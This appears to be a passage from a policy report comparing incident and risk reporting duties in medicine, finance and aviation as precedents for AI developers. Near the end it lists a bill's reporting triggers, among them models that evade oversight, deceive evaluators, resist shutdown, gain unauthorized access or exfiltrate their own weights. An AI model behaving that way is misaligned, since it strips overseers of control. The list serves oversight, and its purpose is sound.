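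Copying ASRS would be difficult for other reasons. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would support such a system, because the companies compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs rely on labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Wei and Heim also warn that copying the close relationship between the FAA and the airlines could lead to an AI regulator that serves the companies it oversees.

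The protection ASRS offers in exchange for reports would also help AI workers less. A pilot who reports a mistake may avoid losing a license, but AI researchers don't need a license to work. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs or being sued for revealing company secrets, and a regulator's promise not to fine them would not protect them from either. Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of plane, but perhaps a dozen people have seen a particular test result for an unreleased model. Removing the reporter's name would do little to hide who they were, a concern the small railroad also had.

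## How does medicine report a rise in risk?

Some rules in medicine require companies to report a rise in risk itself. A company testing a drug in the United States must report laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, even if nobody has been hurt. It must also report when a serious side effect becomes more common. In the European Union, makers of medical devices must report when minor problems increase by more than chance would explain.

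Medical reporting has a mixed record. Doctors leave most side effects unreported, while drug companies send regulators thousands of reports of little use. The US regulator received a serious warning about the painkiller Vioxx roughly four years before the drug left the market.

### Findings and rates in drug trials

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug trials in the United States. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people must first file an investigational new drug application, or IND. The company or institution responsible for the trial is its sponsor. Under *IND safety reporting*, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), the sponsor must tell the FDA and every doctor running a trial of the drug about any of the following:

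1. *An unexpected serious reaction*, if there is evidence that the drug caused it.
2. *Findings from other studies of people* that suggest a significant risk.
3. *Findings from animals or cells* that suggest a significant risk to people, such as signs that the drug causes cancer.
4. *An increased rate*, meaning a "clinically important increase" in a serious suspected reaction over the rate listed in the trial's plan or the investigator brochure, which summarizes for doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug.

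The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report after it determines that the information qualifies. If an unexpected reaction may have killed someone or put a patient at immediate risk of death, the sponsor has 7 days from when it first receives the information. A sponsor can therefore delay the 15-day deadline by taking longer to decide whether, for example, an ambiguous rat study qualifies, but it can't delay the 7-day deadline this way.

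The rule limits this deliberation by requiring sponsors to promptly review all safety information they receive, including unpublished papers and reports from foreign regulators. A similar duty for AI developers might have shortened the delay over Anthropic's visa applications, where the evidence had apparently been in test records for weeks or months.

The second and third items are the closest thing in medicine to a duty to report a newly discovered hazard. The findings only have to "suggest" a significant risk, and it doesn't matter whether the sponsor or someone else did the study. Under the rule, a reportable finding would ordinarily lead to a safety-related change in how the sponsor runs the trial or in what it tells doctors and patients, so sponsors can use that as a practical test of significance.

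This test is clever because a company can't easily call a finding trivial after changing its precautions in response. OpenAI paused some internal activities in August 2026 when it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Under an AI version of the rule, that pause would have been good evidence that the company had something to report. The obvious weakness is that a company could delay the precaution to avoid reporting, although it would then be in an awkward position if anyone got hurt.

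The fourth item depends more on judgment. Suppose the brochure lists serious liver injury in 1 of every 1,000 patients and a new trial finds it in 4 of every 1,000. Most doctors would probably call that increase clinically important, but the rule doesn't specify a numerical threshold or statistical test. An increase is also judged against the listed rate, so a vague brochure makes it harder to establish.

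Filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm. The European Commission has said much the same about AI incident reports, but the FDA's protection is written into its regulation.

### Trend reporting for medical devices

The EU's rule for medical devices is more statistical. Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to report a "statistically significant increase" in the frequency or severity of minor incidents or expected side effects. The duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of the device's benefits and risks, and has led or may lead to risks that the benefits don't justify. Serious incidents have a separate reporting rule.

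Before it sees any increase, the manufacturer must state the expected frequency of each kind of problem in its technical documentation, and the statistical method and counting period in its surveillance plan. This makes it harder to pick a convenient baseline or test after the numbers look bad.

The manufacturer of a skin patch that measures blood sugar might expect it to irritate the skin of 2 in every 1,000 patients each quarter. If 10,000 patients wore the patch last quarter, the manufacturer would expect 20 cases. If it recorded 31, the 11 extra cases could be due to a real increase in risk or to chance.

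If cases occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of *k* cases when the expected number is *λ*:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If *λ* is 20, the probability of 31 or more cases is about 1.3%. If the manufacturer's plan treats anything below 5% as statistically significant, 31 cases is a significant increase. So is 29, but 28 is not, because the probability of 28 or more cases is 5.2%.

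The same test behaves very differently when the number of patients changes:

| Patients in the quarter | Expected cases | Recorded cases | Increase | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 31 | 55% | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,080 | 4% | 4% |

A significance test on 500 patients misses a doubling of the rate, while one on a million patients detects a 4% increase that hardly matters. Article 88 therefore doesn't rely on statistical significance alone. A manufacturer that tests one kind of problem every quarter at the 5% level should also expect roughly one false alarm every five years, and more if it tracks many kinds.

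Guidance on the details is still unsettled, and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU's member states, has circulated at least two drafts. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024) gives examples of what should be reported, such as a minor problem whose probability rises from "remote" to "occasional" in the manufacturer's own risk categories. For diagnostic tests, which have a parallel rule, one example is a test that proves less accurate than stated in its documentation. A close analogy would be an AI model whose safeguards block fewer dangerous requests than its developer told the regulator.

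The 2024 draft required quantitative data. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025) also allows a qualitative assessment when those data are insufficient, and lets manufacturers choose the statistical technique that best suits their data. This flexibility is sensible, but a manufacturer could use it to choose a technique that rarely signals a rise.

A manufacturer that reports a rise but takes no action must justify this to the national authority, which can do its own assessment and order corrective measures. Under the 2024 draft, the manufacturer closes the case with a final report only when its fix has worked, which generally means the number of events has fallen back below the threshold. However, Article 88 sets no deadline in days for the first report.

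The EU may soon change these rules. A December 2025 European Commission proposal, published by the Council of the EU, would drop the condition that the risk be unacceptable when weighed against the benefits. Manufacturers would then have to report some increases in risk earlier. The proposal would also extend the general deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 30. The European Parliament planned to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

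### Data monitoring committees

In many drug trials, the patients, their doctors and usually the sponsor's own team don't know who is getting the drug, because knowing could bias the results. This blinding makes a rise in risk hard to notice. If 30 elderly patients in a trial have heart attacks, that could be normal for their age, or 25 of the 30 could be taking the drug.

A data monitoring committee is a team of experts who regularly review a trial's data and recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial (Hall Render, *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024). Its members are generally independent of the sponsor. The committee is often the only group with access to unblinded data, but the sponsor makes the final decision (Bierer, 2016). FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, though many large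 trials have one anyway.

The committee reports to the sponsor, which has the legal duty to report to the FDA. The FDA's safety-reporting rule doesn't mention these committees. The agency's guidance advises sponsors to pass on every safety-related recommendation, even if the reaction isn't serious, according to FDAnews' *DMC, Sponsor Should Be Largely, But Not Entirely Independent* (2009).

FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) covers what happens after a committee warns of an increased rate of serious, unanticipated events. According to National Law Review, the sponsor must investigate, and must inform the FDA if it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that its product is responsible. The draft would replace the current guidance, but Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* notes that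 it is not in effect.

Under this arrangement, the people who first see the danger depend on the company to pass on the warning. They may be able to go to the regulator themselves, but that probably depends mostly on their committee's charter and its members' confidentiality agreements.

In March 2021, the committee monitoring the US trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine told two federal health agencies, as well as AstraZeneca, that the company's announcement of 79% efficacy might have used outdated data. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the concern public within hours, and two days later AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76%. The committee had a government official to contact because the government had helped pay for the trial and the institute had convened the committee, but a committee appointed by a company might not have such a contact.

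A single doctor in a trial is poorly placed to report an increased rate of adverse events. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011) argues that some assessments require the entire safety database, which no individual doctor in the trial can see. The duty to report an increased rate therefore has to fall on someone with the pooled results, though a doctor or an outside AI evaluator could be expected to report a striking finding of their own.

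### Missing reports and useless reports

Once a drug is on the market, regulators depend heavily on reports from doctors and patients, which are voluntary in the United States. The FDA collects them through MedWatch, which Wei and Heim describe as one main system with different formats for different reporters.

Most side effects are never reported to such systems. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies generally looked for side effects more thoroughly, for example by searching medical records, and compared the results with what doctors had reported. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. For serious or severe reactions, the figures were somewhat lower in general practice but still very high in hospitals.

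The 94% figure is rough because the studies used different methods and often covered well-known side effects that a busy doctor might not bother to report. Underreporting still makes trends in the reports unreliable, as with NASA's aviation system. If doctors report 6% of cases one year and 12% the next, the number of reports doubles even if the drug is no more dangerous.

Hospitals' internal systems do only slightly better. For a study published in 2012, the inspector general of the US health department had doctors review Medicare patients' records for signs of harm caused by their care, then checked whether hospital staff had reported each case internally. Staff had not reported 86% of the events. They had missed 62% of all events mainly because they did not consider them reportable. A clearer definition of a reportable event might help with those, but not with the other 25% of events,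 which were of a kind staff usually reported.

Many of the reports that hospitals receive involve no harm. *Voluntary Electronic Reporting of Medical Errors and Adverse Events* (Milch et al., 2006) analyzed 92,547 reports from 26 US hospitals. Of the roughly 49,000 events that reached a patient, 67% caused no harm, and about 1% caused permanent or life-threatening harm or contributed to a death. Harmless events can reveal the same hazards as harmful ones, but someone has to read the reports to find them.

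Drug trials have had a problem with over-reporting. Before 2010, sponsors often reported every serious event in a trial, even if they had little reason to blame the drug. For example, a report that one patient in a cancer trial has died of cancer contains almost no information about the drug. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Issues Final Rule* explains that this over-reporting made it harder and slower for the FDA to detect real dangers.

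*Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010) tightened the FDA's rule so that the agency would get "relevant and useful safety information". Since then, sponsors have had to report an event only if there is evidence that the drug caused it. One case can be enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as certain kinds of liver injury. Sponsors have to report events that patients often suffer anyway, such as heart attacks in older people, only if there is evidence that they are more frequent among those taking the drug.

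The new rule didn't stop companies from sending too many reports. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jarow and colleagues at the FDA found that the agency's cancer office had received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014. They judged only 22 (14%) of a random sample of 160 reports to be informative. Companies presumably thought it safer to send a useless report than to be caught withholding an important one.

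Doctors can report too little while sponsors report too much, because their incentives differ. A doctor gains little from filling in a form, but a sponsor can get into trouble for leaving something out. AI developers with a legal duty to report would have incentives like a sponsor's.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), draw on medicine and other fields to design a reporting system for AI. They warn that broad or ambiguous duties can discourage participation or overwhelm the system with poor data. They recommend starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leaving lesser harms to voluntary reporting. This is reasonable for a system that covers millions of users, but less persuasive for dangerous findings about frontier models, which only a few developers would have to report. A narrow definition can also miss incidents,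 as California's experience with the Hugging Face attack shows.

### Vioxx

In 1999, the drug company Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller that was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older ones. To test this, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, which gave about 8,000 arthritis patients either Vioxx or the older drug naproxen.

In November 1999, according to an NPR timeline, the trial's data monitoring committee learned that 79 patients on Vioxx had suffered serious heart problems or died, compared with 41 on naproxen. If the drugs were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The committee let the trial continue but recommended that Merck plan a separate analysis of the heart problems.

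When VIGOR ended in 2000, the full results showed 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck favored the second explanation, but naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, a far larger effect than aspirin's.

Merck told the FDA of Vioxx's heart risk in 2000, and the agency's outside advisers discussed it in public in February 2001. But the warning did not appear on the drug's label until April 2002. The FDA had to negotiate label changes with manufacturers until 2007, when Congress gave it the power to order them. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after the committee monitoring another trial, this one with a placebo group, found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar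 events.

*Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) examined whether the risk from Vioxx (rofecoxib) could have been detected sooner. It pooled the trials in the order in which their results had become available. By the end of 2000, the combined data showed that patients taking Vioxx had about 2.3 times the usual risk of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). Merck disputed the analysis, but if the analysis was correct, the drug stayed on the market for almost four years too long. Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

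The FDA has also received analyses that made a drug's risk look smaller. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from lawsuits to examine two trials of Vioxx in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In April 2001, Merck's internal analysis found 34 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among those assigned to a placebo. In July, the company sent the FDA an analysis that mostly left out people who had died after they stopped taking the drug. It showed a much smaller difference, with 29 deaths in the Vioxx group and 17 in the placebo group. An AI developer could similarly report only the results from the test conditions that make its model look safest, so a duty to report findings needs to cover the underlying data and the company's other analyses.

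### When there is nothing to count

Medicine's rules on rates and trends compare the number of events with a baseline. This doesn't work for the hacking model in the opening example. In January the model has no users and has caused no attacks, so the expected and recorded numbers of incidents are both zero, and no statistical test could find an increase. The attack on the hospital in July would be the first event, and a regulator would need several more to identify a trend.

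A clean record is also weak evidence that a model is safe. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) popularized a rule for doctors. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So a million uses of an AI model without a catastrophe would be compatible with a rate as high as 3 per million, or 3,000 catastrophes in a billion uses.

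Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. Unlike patients, who don't try to make a drug more harmful, attackers search for requests that get past a model's safeguards. When one of them publishes a method that works, the risk can rise suddenly.

A mild version of this problem arises under the EU's device rules when a new kind of event appears. If the event is serious, the manufacturer must report it as an incident. If not, under MDCG's drafts, the manufacturer should analyze the event, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and record an expected rate. Only then can the manufacturer look for a trend. A dangerous new ability in an AI model nearly always lacks an expected rate too, and the first event it causes could be a disaster.

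Trend reporting could still be useful for AI harms that are common enough to count, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot with millions of users. For rare catastrophes and for models that a company uses only internally, the FDA's rule on laboratory findings is a much better precedent. Under that rule, a sponsor that learns its drug causes tumors in rats must report the finding without waiting to see how many patients develop cancer.

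But drug companies have a better idea than AI developers of what their laboratory findings mean for people. The FDA's rule gives the example of serious organ damage in animals at or near the dose patients are likely to receive. AI models have no equivalent of a dose, and researchers have much less experience predicting real attacks from test scores.

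## How does finance report growing danger?

In a drug trial, the outside experts who spot a danger tell the company, and the company tells the regulator. Finance relies less on companies to pass on warnings. If the auditor of a US public company finds serious lawbreaking that the company neither fixes nor reports, the auditor has to tell the government. A British bank's auditor may have to go to the regulator even if the bank is cooperating. These duties are the closest precedent for requiring AI evaluators to report danger, because auditors, like evaluators, are outsiders whom the company usually hires and gives access to its private records.

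Financial rules mostly exist to protect investors and depositors and to catch criminals, so they work less well when a company's product endangers other people. Still, one of these rules has already led a company to disclose a rising AI risk. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

### Section 10A

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It covers the auditors of companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including companies that have filed to go public but have not yet done so. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the process has five steps:

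1. The auditor comes across information suggesting that the company has, or may have, broken any law. It works out whether a violation is likely and how it could affect the company's accounts.
2. Unless the violation is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management "as soon as practicable" and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor reports directly to the full board if it concludes that the violation has a material effect on the accounts, that the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure will probably justify resigning or departing from a standard audit report.
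4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must resign or send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor that resigns still has to send the report.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the SEC should hear from the company by Tuesday or from the auditor by Wednesday. The rule about resignation stops an auditor from dropping an awkward client and saying nothing. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what it says in the report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that willfully fails to send one.

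The deadlines are less strict than they look, however, because they apply only to the last two steps, and an auditor could spend months on the first three. The company also gets a chance to fix the problem, and if it does, the SEC may never hear about it. This is reasonable for an accounting violation that the company can correct. It would be riskier for a dangerous AI model, because the developer might wrongly believe its fix had worked.

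Section 10A also applies only to illegal acts, so it doesn't require a report when a company's legal business becomes much more dangerous. Even a violation of an AI safety law might not be reported to the SEC. If an auditor learned that a large developer had illegally hidden a critical safety incident from California, it would have to tell the developer's management. But the maximum fine of $1 million would barely affect the developer's accounts, so the report would probably go no further.

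The law makes auditors assess one future risk. In every audit, they must evaluate whether there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business through the next fiscal year. Auditors who have such doubts normally describe them in their published report.

### How often auditors use it

GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) counted only 29 Section 10A reports from 1996 to May 2003, a period that included the Enron and WorldCom frauds. John Dingell, the congressman who had requested the count, called the numbers "abysmal" in a statement on the Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' website. He had reason to expect more from Section 10A, because the 1995 law that created it had also made it harder for defrauded investors to hold companies and their accountants responsible.

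The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission "Rule 10A-1"* gives an average of about five reports a year over the reporting requirement's first 15 years and attributes the low number to the "high reporting threshold".

It's hard to tell whether this is a failure. The accountants' professional body told GAO that companies usually deal with a violation once the auditor raises it. The SEC argues that the duty gives auditors more leverage over management. If so, most of the benefit comes from the threat of a report, which can't be measured by counting reports.

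But some auditors didn't report when they should have. By May 2003, the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, and five ended in suspensions of one to ten years. GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* noted that auditors or companies had filed six reports by December 1999, and that the SEC had also looked for missing reports and found seven cases in which one might have been due. The SEC decided that four had needed no report, and the other three became active enforcement cases.

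The reports that did arrive were useful. The SEC investigated all 29, and by May 2003 it had taken action against 8 of the companies, was still investigating 10, and had closed 11 cases without formal action. Some of those 11 companies had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC.

The SEC could find missing reports partly because public companies must announce when an auditor leaves and disclose certain disagreements with it. SEC staff check these announcements for signs of an unreported violation. An AI regulator could make similar checks if developers had to announce when they dismissed an evaluator or one quit.

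Looking for missing reports takes staff and political support, though. InvestmentNews' *SEC, PCAOB audit enforcement hits multiyear lows during leadership shakeups* reports that the SEC brought 10 accounting and auditing cases of all kinds in 2025, down from 31 in 2024.

### British bank auditors and BCCI

The British duty came out of the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which was registered in Luxembourg and run largely from London. For years BCCI hid enormous losses with fake loans and unrecorded deposits. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, found signs of false transactions in early 1990, and the Bank of England, which supervised banks at the time, learned of some of these concerns that spring. The Bank of England didn't close BCCI until July 1991, after a report it had commissioned from Price Waterhouse described fraud on a huge scale.

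Britain's Banking Act 1987 allowed auditors to give the Bank of England relevant information in good faith without breaching their duty of confidentiality to their clients, but did not require them to. Lord Justice Bingham, the judge who led the official inquiry, recommended in 1992 that Parliament turn this right into a duty, and regulations did so in 1994. The EU adopted a similar duty for its member states in 1995.

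The current rules rest on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which keeps the right and the duty separate. Auditors *may* tell the regulator anything they learned as auditors, and give their opinion of it, if they act in good faith and reasonably believe that it is relevant to the regulator's work. This doesn't breach any duty they owe the bank, whether or not the regulator asked. They *must* tell the regulator if they reasonably believe, for example, that:

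- the bank may have broken a rule, and the breach may be of material significance to the regulator
- information may be of material significance to whether the bank meets, and will continue to meet, the conditions for its license
- the bank may cease to be a going concern, meaning that it may be unable to stay in business

The British duty on bank auditors comes much closer than Section 10A to a duty to report a rise in risk. Its conditions use the word "may", which lets an auditor report before it is sure, and they cover dangers to a bank's license or survival, which can arise without the bank breaking any law. The duty applies whether or not the bank fixes the problem. Under British auditing standards, auditors should report without undue delay, and should not warn the bank's directors first if they doubt the directors' integrity.

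The duty covers only what auditors come across in their normal work and doesn't require them to search for reportable problems. Even with this duty in place, bank auditors and regulators rarely met in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2011, a House of Lords committee called this a "dereliction of duty" by both. Parliament later required the bank regulator to make arrangements for exchanging information and opinions with auditors.

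Legal permission to report would matter at least as much for AI evaluators, who often sign confidentiality agreements with the developers whose models they test. If a law required evaluators to report but didn't override those agreements, they would have to break one or the other.

### Suspicious activity reports

Banks also have to report on their customers. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves criminal money, evades the reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. A common example is a customer who deposits $9,500 in cash every few days, apparently to avoid the report that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000.

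The bank has 30 days to file a report after it first detects the suspicious facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. In urgent cases, such as ongoing money laundering, it must also phone law enforcement immediately. Because "reason to suspect" is enough to require a report, a bank can't excuse a missed one by saying that nobody there drew the obvious conclusion.

The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The bank and its staff may not tell the customer about it, since a money launderer who knew would move the money. In return, the law protects the bank and its staff from civil lawsuits over the report.

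A ban on warning the subject of a report makes sense when the subject is a criminal. An AI developer that reports a user who seems to be designing a biological weapon might reasonably be barred from warning that user. But the ban would be a bad rule for an evaluator reporting a flaw in a developer's safeguards, because the developer has to fix the flaw.

FinCEN received about 4.6 million SARs in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 12,600 a day. Evidence conflicts on how many are useful. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 banks that reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs in 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of SARs.

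The institute's members would like to file fewer reports, and its measure leaves out investigators who search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. In 2020, GAO estimated from a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies that more than 72% of their investigators and other relevant staff had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, including SARs, between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because most investigators may find the database useful even if nobody reads most of the reports in it.

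Many SARs are defensive, like many of the reports that drug companies send the FDA. Banks have good reason to file when in doubt. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion after it failed to monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. In a 2011 paper, the economist Előd Takáts called this kind of over-reporting "crying wolf". He argued that very high fines for missing reports can make the system less informative, because banks report almost everything and stop separating the worrying cases from the rest.

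Suppose 10 of a bank's 1,000 transactions are criminal, and investigators have time to examine 50 reports. A careful bank files 20 reports, which include 8 of the criminal transactions, and the investigators find all 8. A defensive bank files 200 reports, which include 9 of the criminal transactions. If the investigators choose 50 of those reports at random, they will find only about 2 of the crimes, even though this bank reported more of them.

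Takáts suggests lowering fines and charging a fee for each report. A fee could discourage AI developers from sharing bad news, but the authority could get some of the same benefit by requiring them to rank their reports by urgency.

Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) doesn't generally oblige a bank to stop doing business with the customer. In 2020, journalists investigating more than 2,100 leaked SARs, which covered about $2 trillion in transactions, found that large banks had often kept moving money for customers they had reported. If the authority doesn't respond to reports, a reporting duty can mostly protect the institution that files them.

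### When is a risk material?

Securities law uses a more flexible test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, the US Supreme Court held in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company.

Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied that it was in merger talks when it was. It argued that such talks become material only when the companies agree on price and structure. The court rejected this rule because a merger is so important to a small company that even an uncertain one can matter to investors. By the same reasoning, a developer's finding that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability could be material even if the developer had not reached a conclusion, provided the possible consequences were serious enough.

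Suppose an AI developer is worth $200 billion and faces the three risks below. The last column gives the average loss to everyone else.

| Event | Probability | Loss to shareholders | Probability × loss to shareholders | Probability × loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A big customer leaves | 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion | About zero |
| A regulator forces the company to withdraw its main model | 5% | $60 billion | $3 billion | Small |
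| The model causes a catastrophe that costs others $10 trillion | 0.01% | $200 billion | $20 million | $1 billion |

The forced withdrawal is the most important risk for investors, although it is ten times less likely than losing the customer. The catastrophe matters little to them because they can't lose more than the $200 billion their shares are worth. A 0.01% chance of it costs them $20 million on average. If a new test showed that the chance had risen to that level from 0.001%, their average loss would rise by only $18 million, while the average loss to others would rise by $900 million.

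Courts don't apply the materiality test by multiplying numbers, and it has no fixed cutoff. Investors might also care about the model's test result for other reasons, such as the chance that it would lead to new regulation. But a materiality test based on investors' losses will tend to understate the risks that matter most in AI. A legislature could keep the weighing of probability and magnitude but count harm to the public instead of investors' losses.

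### Having to disclose a material fact

A company doesn't have to disclose a fact just because it is material; something else must create the duty. The Supreme Court wrote in *Basic* that silence is not misleading "absent a duty to disclose", and it confirmed in 2024 that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over pure silence.

Public companies must generally file Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, including bankruptcy, a change of auditor and the departure of a top executive. In 2023 the SEC added material cybersecurity incidents. For these, the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, and it must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. This is a sensible way to discourage companies from putting off the decision, though what counts as unreasonable is open to argument.

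The theft of a valuable model's weights would probably qualify as a cybersecurity incident. The list does not include a model's new ability to hack other people's systems or the discovery that its safeguards don't work.

The other main source is the quarterly report, in which a company must describe any material changes to the risk factors in its last annual report. This is a periodic duty to report changes in risk, though the risks are to investors. In the opening example, a listed developer would have until about mid-May to mention its January test result, and might have released the model by then.

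Investors can sue a company that fails to report a rise in risk, as they did with Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2018, Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue even though Google had fixed the flaw. It reasoned that a company can mislead people by warning that something might happen when it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

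### Anthropic's filing

When a company first sells shares to the public, it must register them with the SEC and describe the material risks of investing. Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the statement mentions existential risk only briefly and that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot".

Anthropic then changed what it told investors about one particular risk. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the successive versions:

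- *October 26.* Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterward.
- *November 2.* It added that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy.
- *November 10.* It wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

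The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company can meet it by observing or expecting progress in AI capabilities that is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. The danger is that AI development could become too fast and too automated for people to understand and control.

Anthropic has not tied this finding to any one model. A day before the November 10 amendment, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. A reporting duty that covered only the risks of individual models could have left this finding unreported.

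Securities law forbade Anthropic to sell shares using a materially misleading prospectus, and buyers can sue if a prospectus contains a material falsehood or omission. The law did not require Anthropic to adopt a threshold or check whether it had met it. But once Anthropic had concluded that it had, continuing to tell investors that it might do so soon would have been risky. The amendment was therefore probably less voluntary than OpenAI's announcements about Astra. As The State of AI observes, companies are liable for what they say in a prospectus, which gives them a reason to be careful that they don't have in ordinary publicity.

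The law required much less disclosure than a safety regulator would want. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic also withheld some of its forecasts from the public version of an assessment by METR, saying that confidential information could speed up its competitors. Outsiders know that Anthropic expects to cross the threshold but can't judge whether that forecast is right.

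An earlier disagreement shows how much a brief disclosure can leave out. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that its progress had accelerated by "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was true, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the company was to its threshold.

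No safety authority had to receive the news or act on it. The SEC reviews filings but doesn't vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Anyone could read the November 10 amendment, but Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so officials who followed only those pages could have missed it.

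The timing also depended on the sale of shares. Anthropic went public on November 19, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the prospectus had to be accurate by then. If the company had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, with no offering planned, securities law would not have required it to file anything. Now that Anthropic is listed, it will have to tell investors about material changes in its risks, a duty to the public that a private developer at the same point does not have.

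## What counts as a significant increase in an AI model's risk?

A law that made developers report a rise in a model's risk could use a broad word like "significant" and let companies, regulators and courts work out what it means, as securities law does with "material". It could also list the findings and events that count. Either way, the law needs a trigger, and there are five main candidates:

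- A model crosses a capability threshold.
- It does much better than the previous model.
- A finding undermines the grounds on which the developer judged the model acceptable.
- A safeguard fails, or the model leaks.
- People start using the same model in a new way, or more people get access to it.

None of these triggers covers every important case. A big improvement over the previous model is probably the worst of the five, even though it sounds closest to a "significant increase". AI improves so fast that reports would be due almost constantly, and test scores are often too noisy to show whether a particular rise is real.

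### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The federal bill that comes closest to a duty to report a rise in risk is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 25 as H.R. 9477. It would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce about any of the following:

- *Resisting control.* A model appears to be trying to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems.
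- *Stolen weights.* Someone steals the model's weights or makes a credible attempt, or the model tries to smuggle them out itself.
- *Hacking.* The model has capabilities that could materially help attacks on important software or critical infrastructure.
- *AI research.* The model, "when unprompted", shows that it can materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI.
- *Weapons.* The model could materially help people get chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
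- *Near misses.* One of the above was reasonably likely to happen and would have been a serious risk, but luck prevented it.
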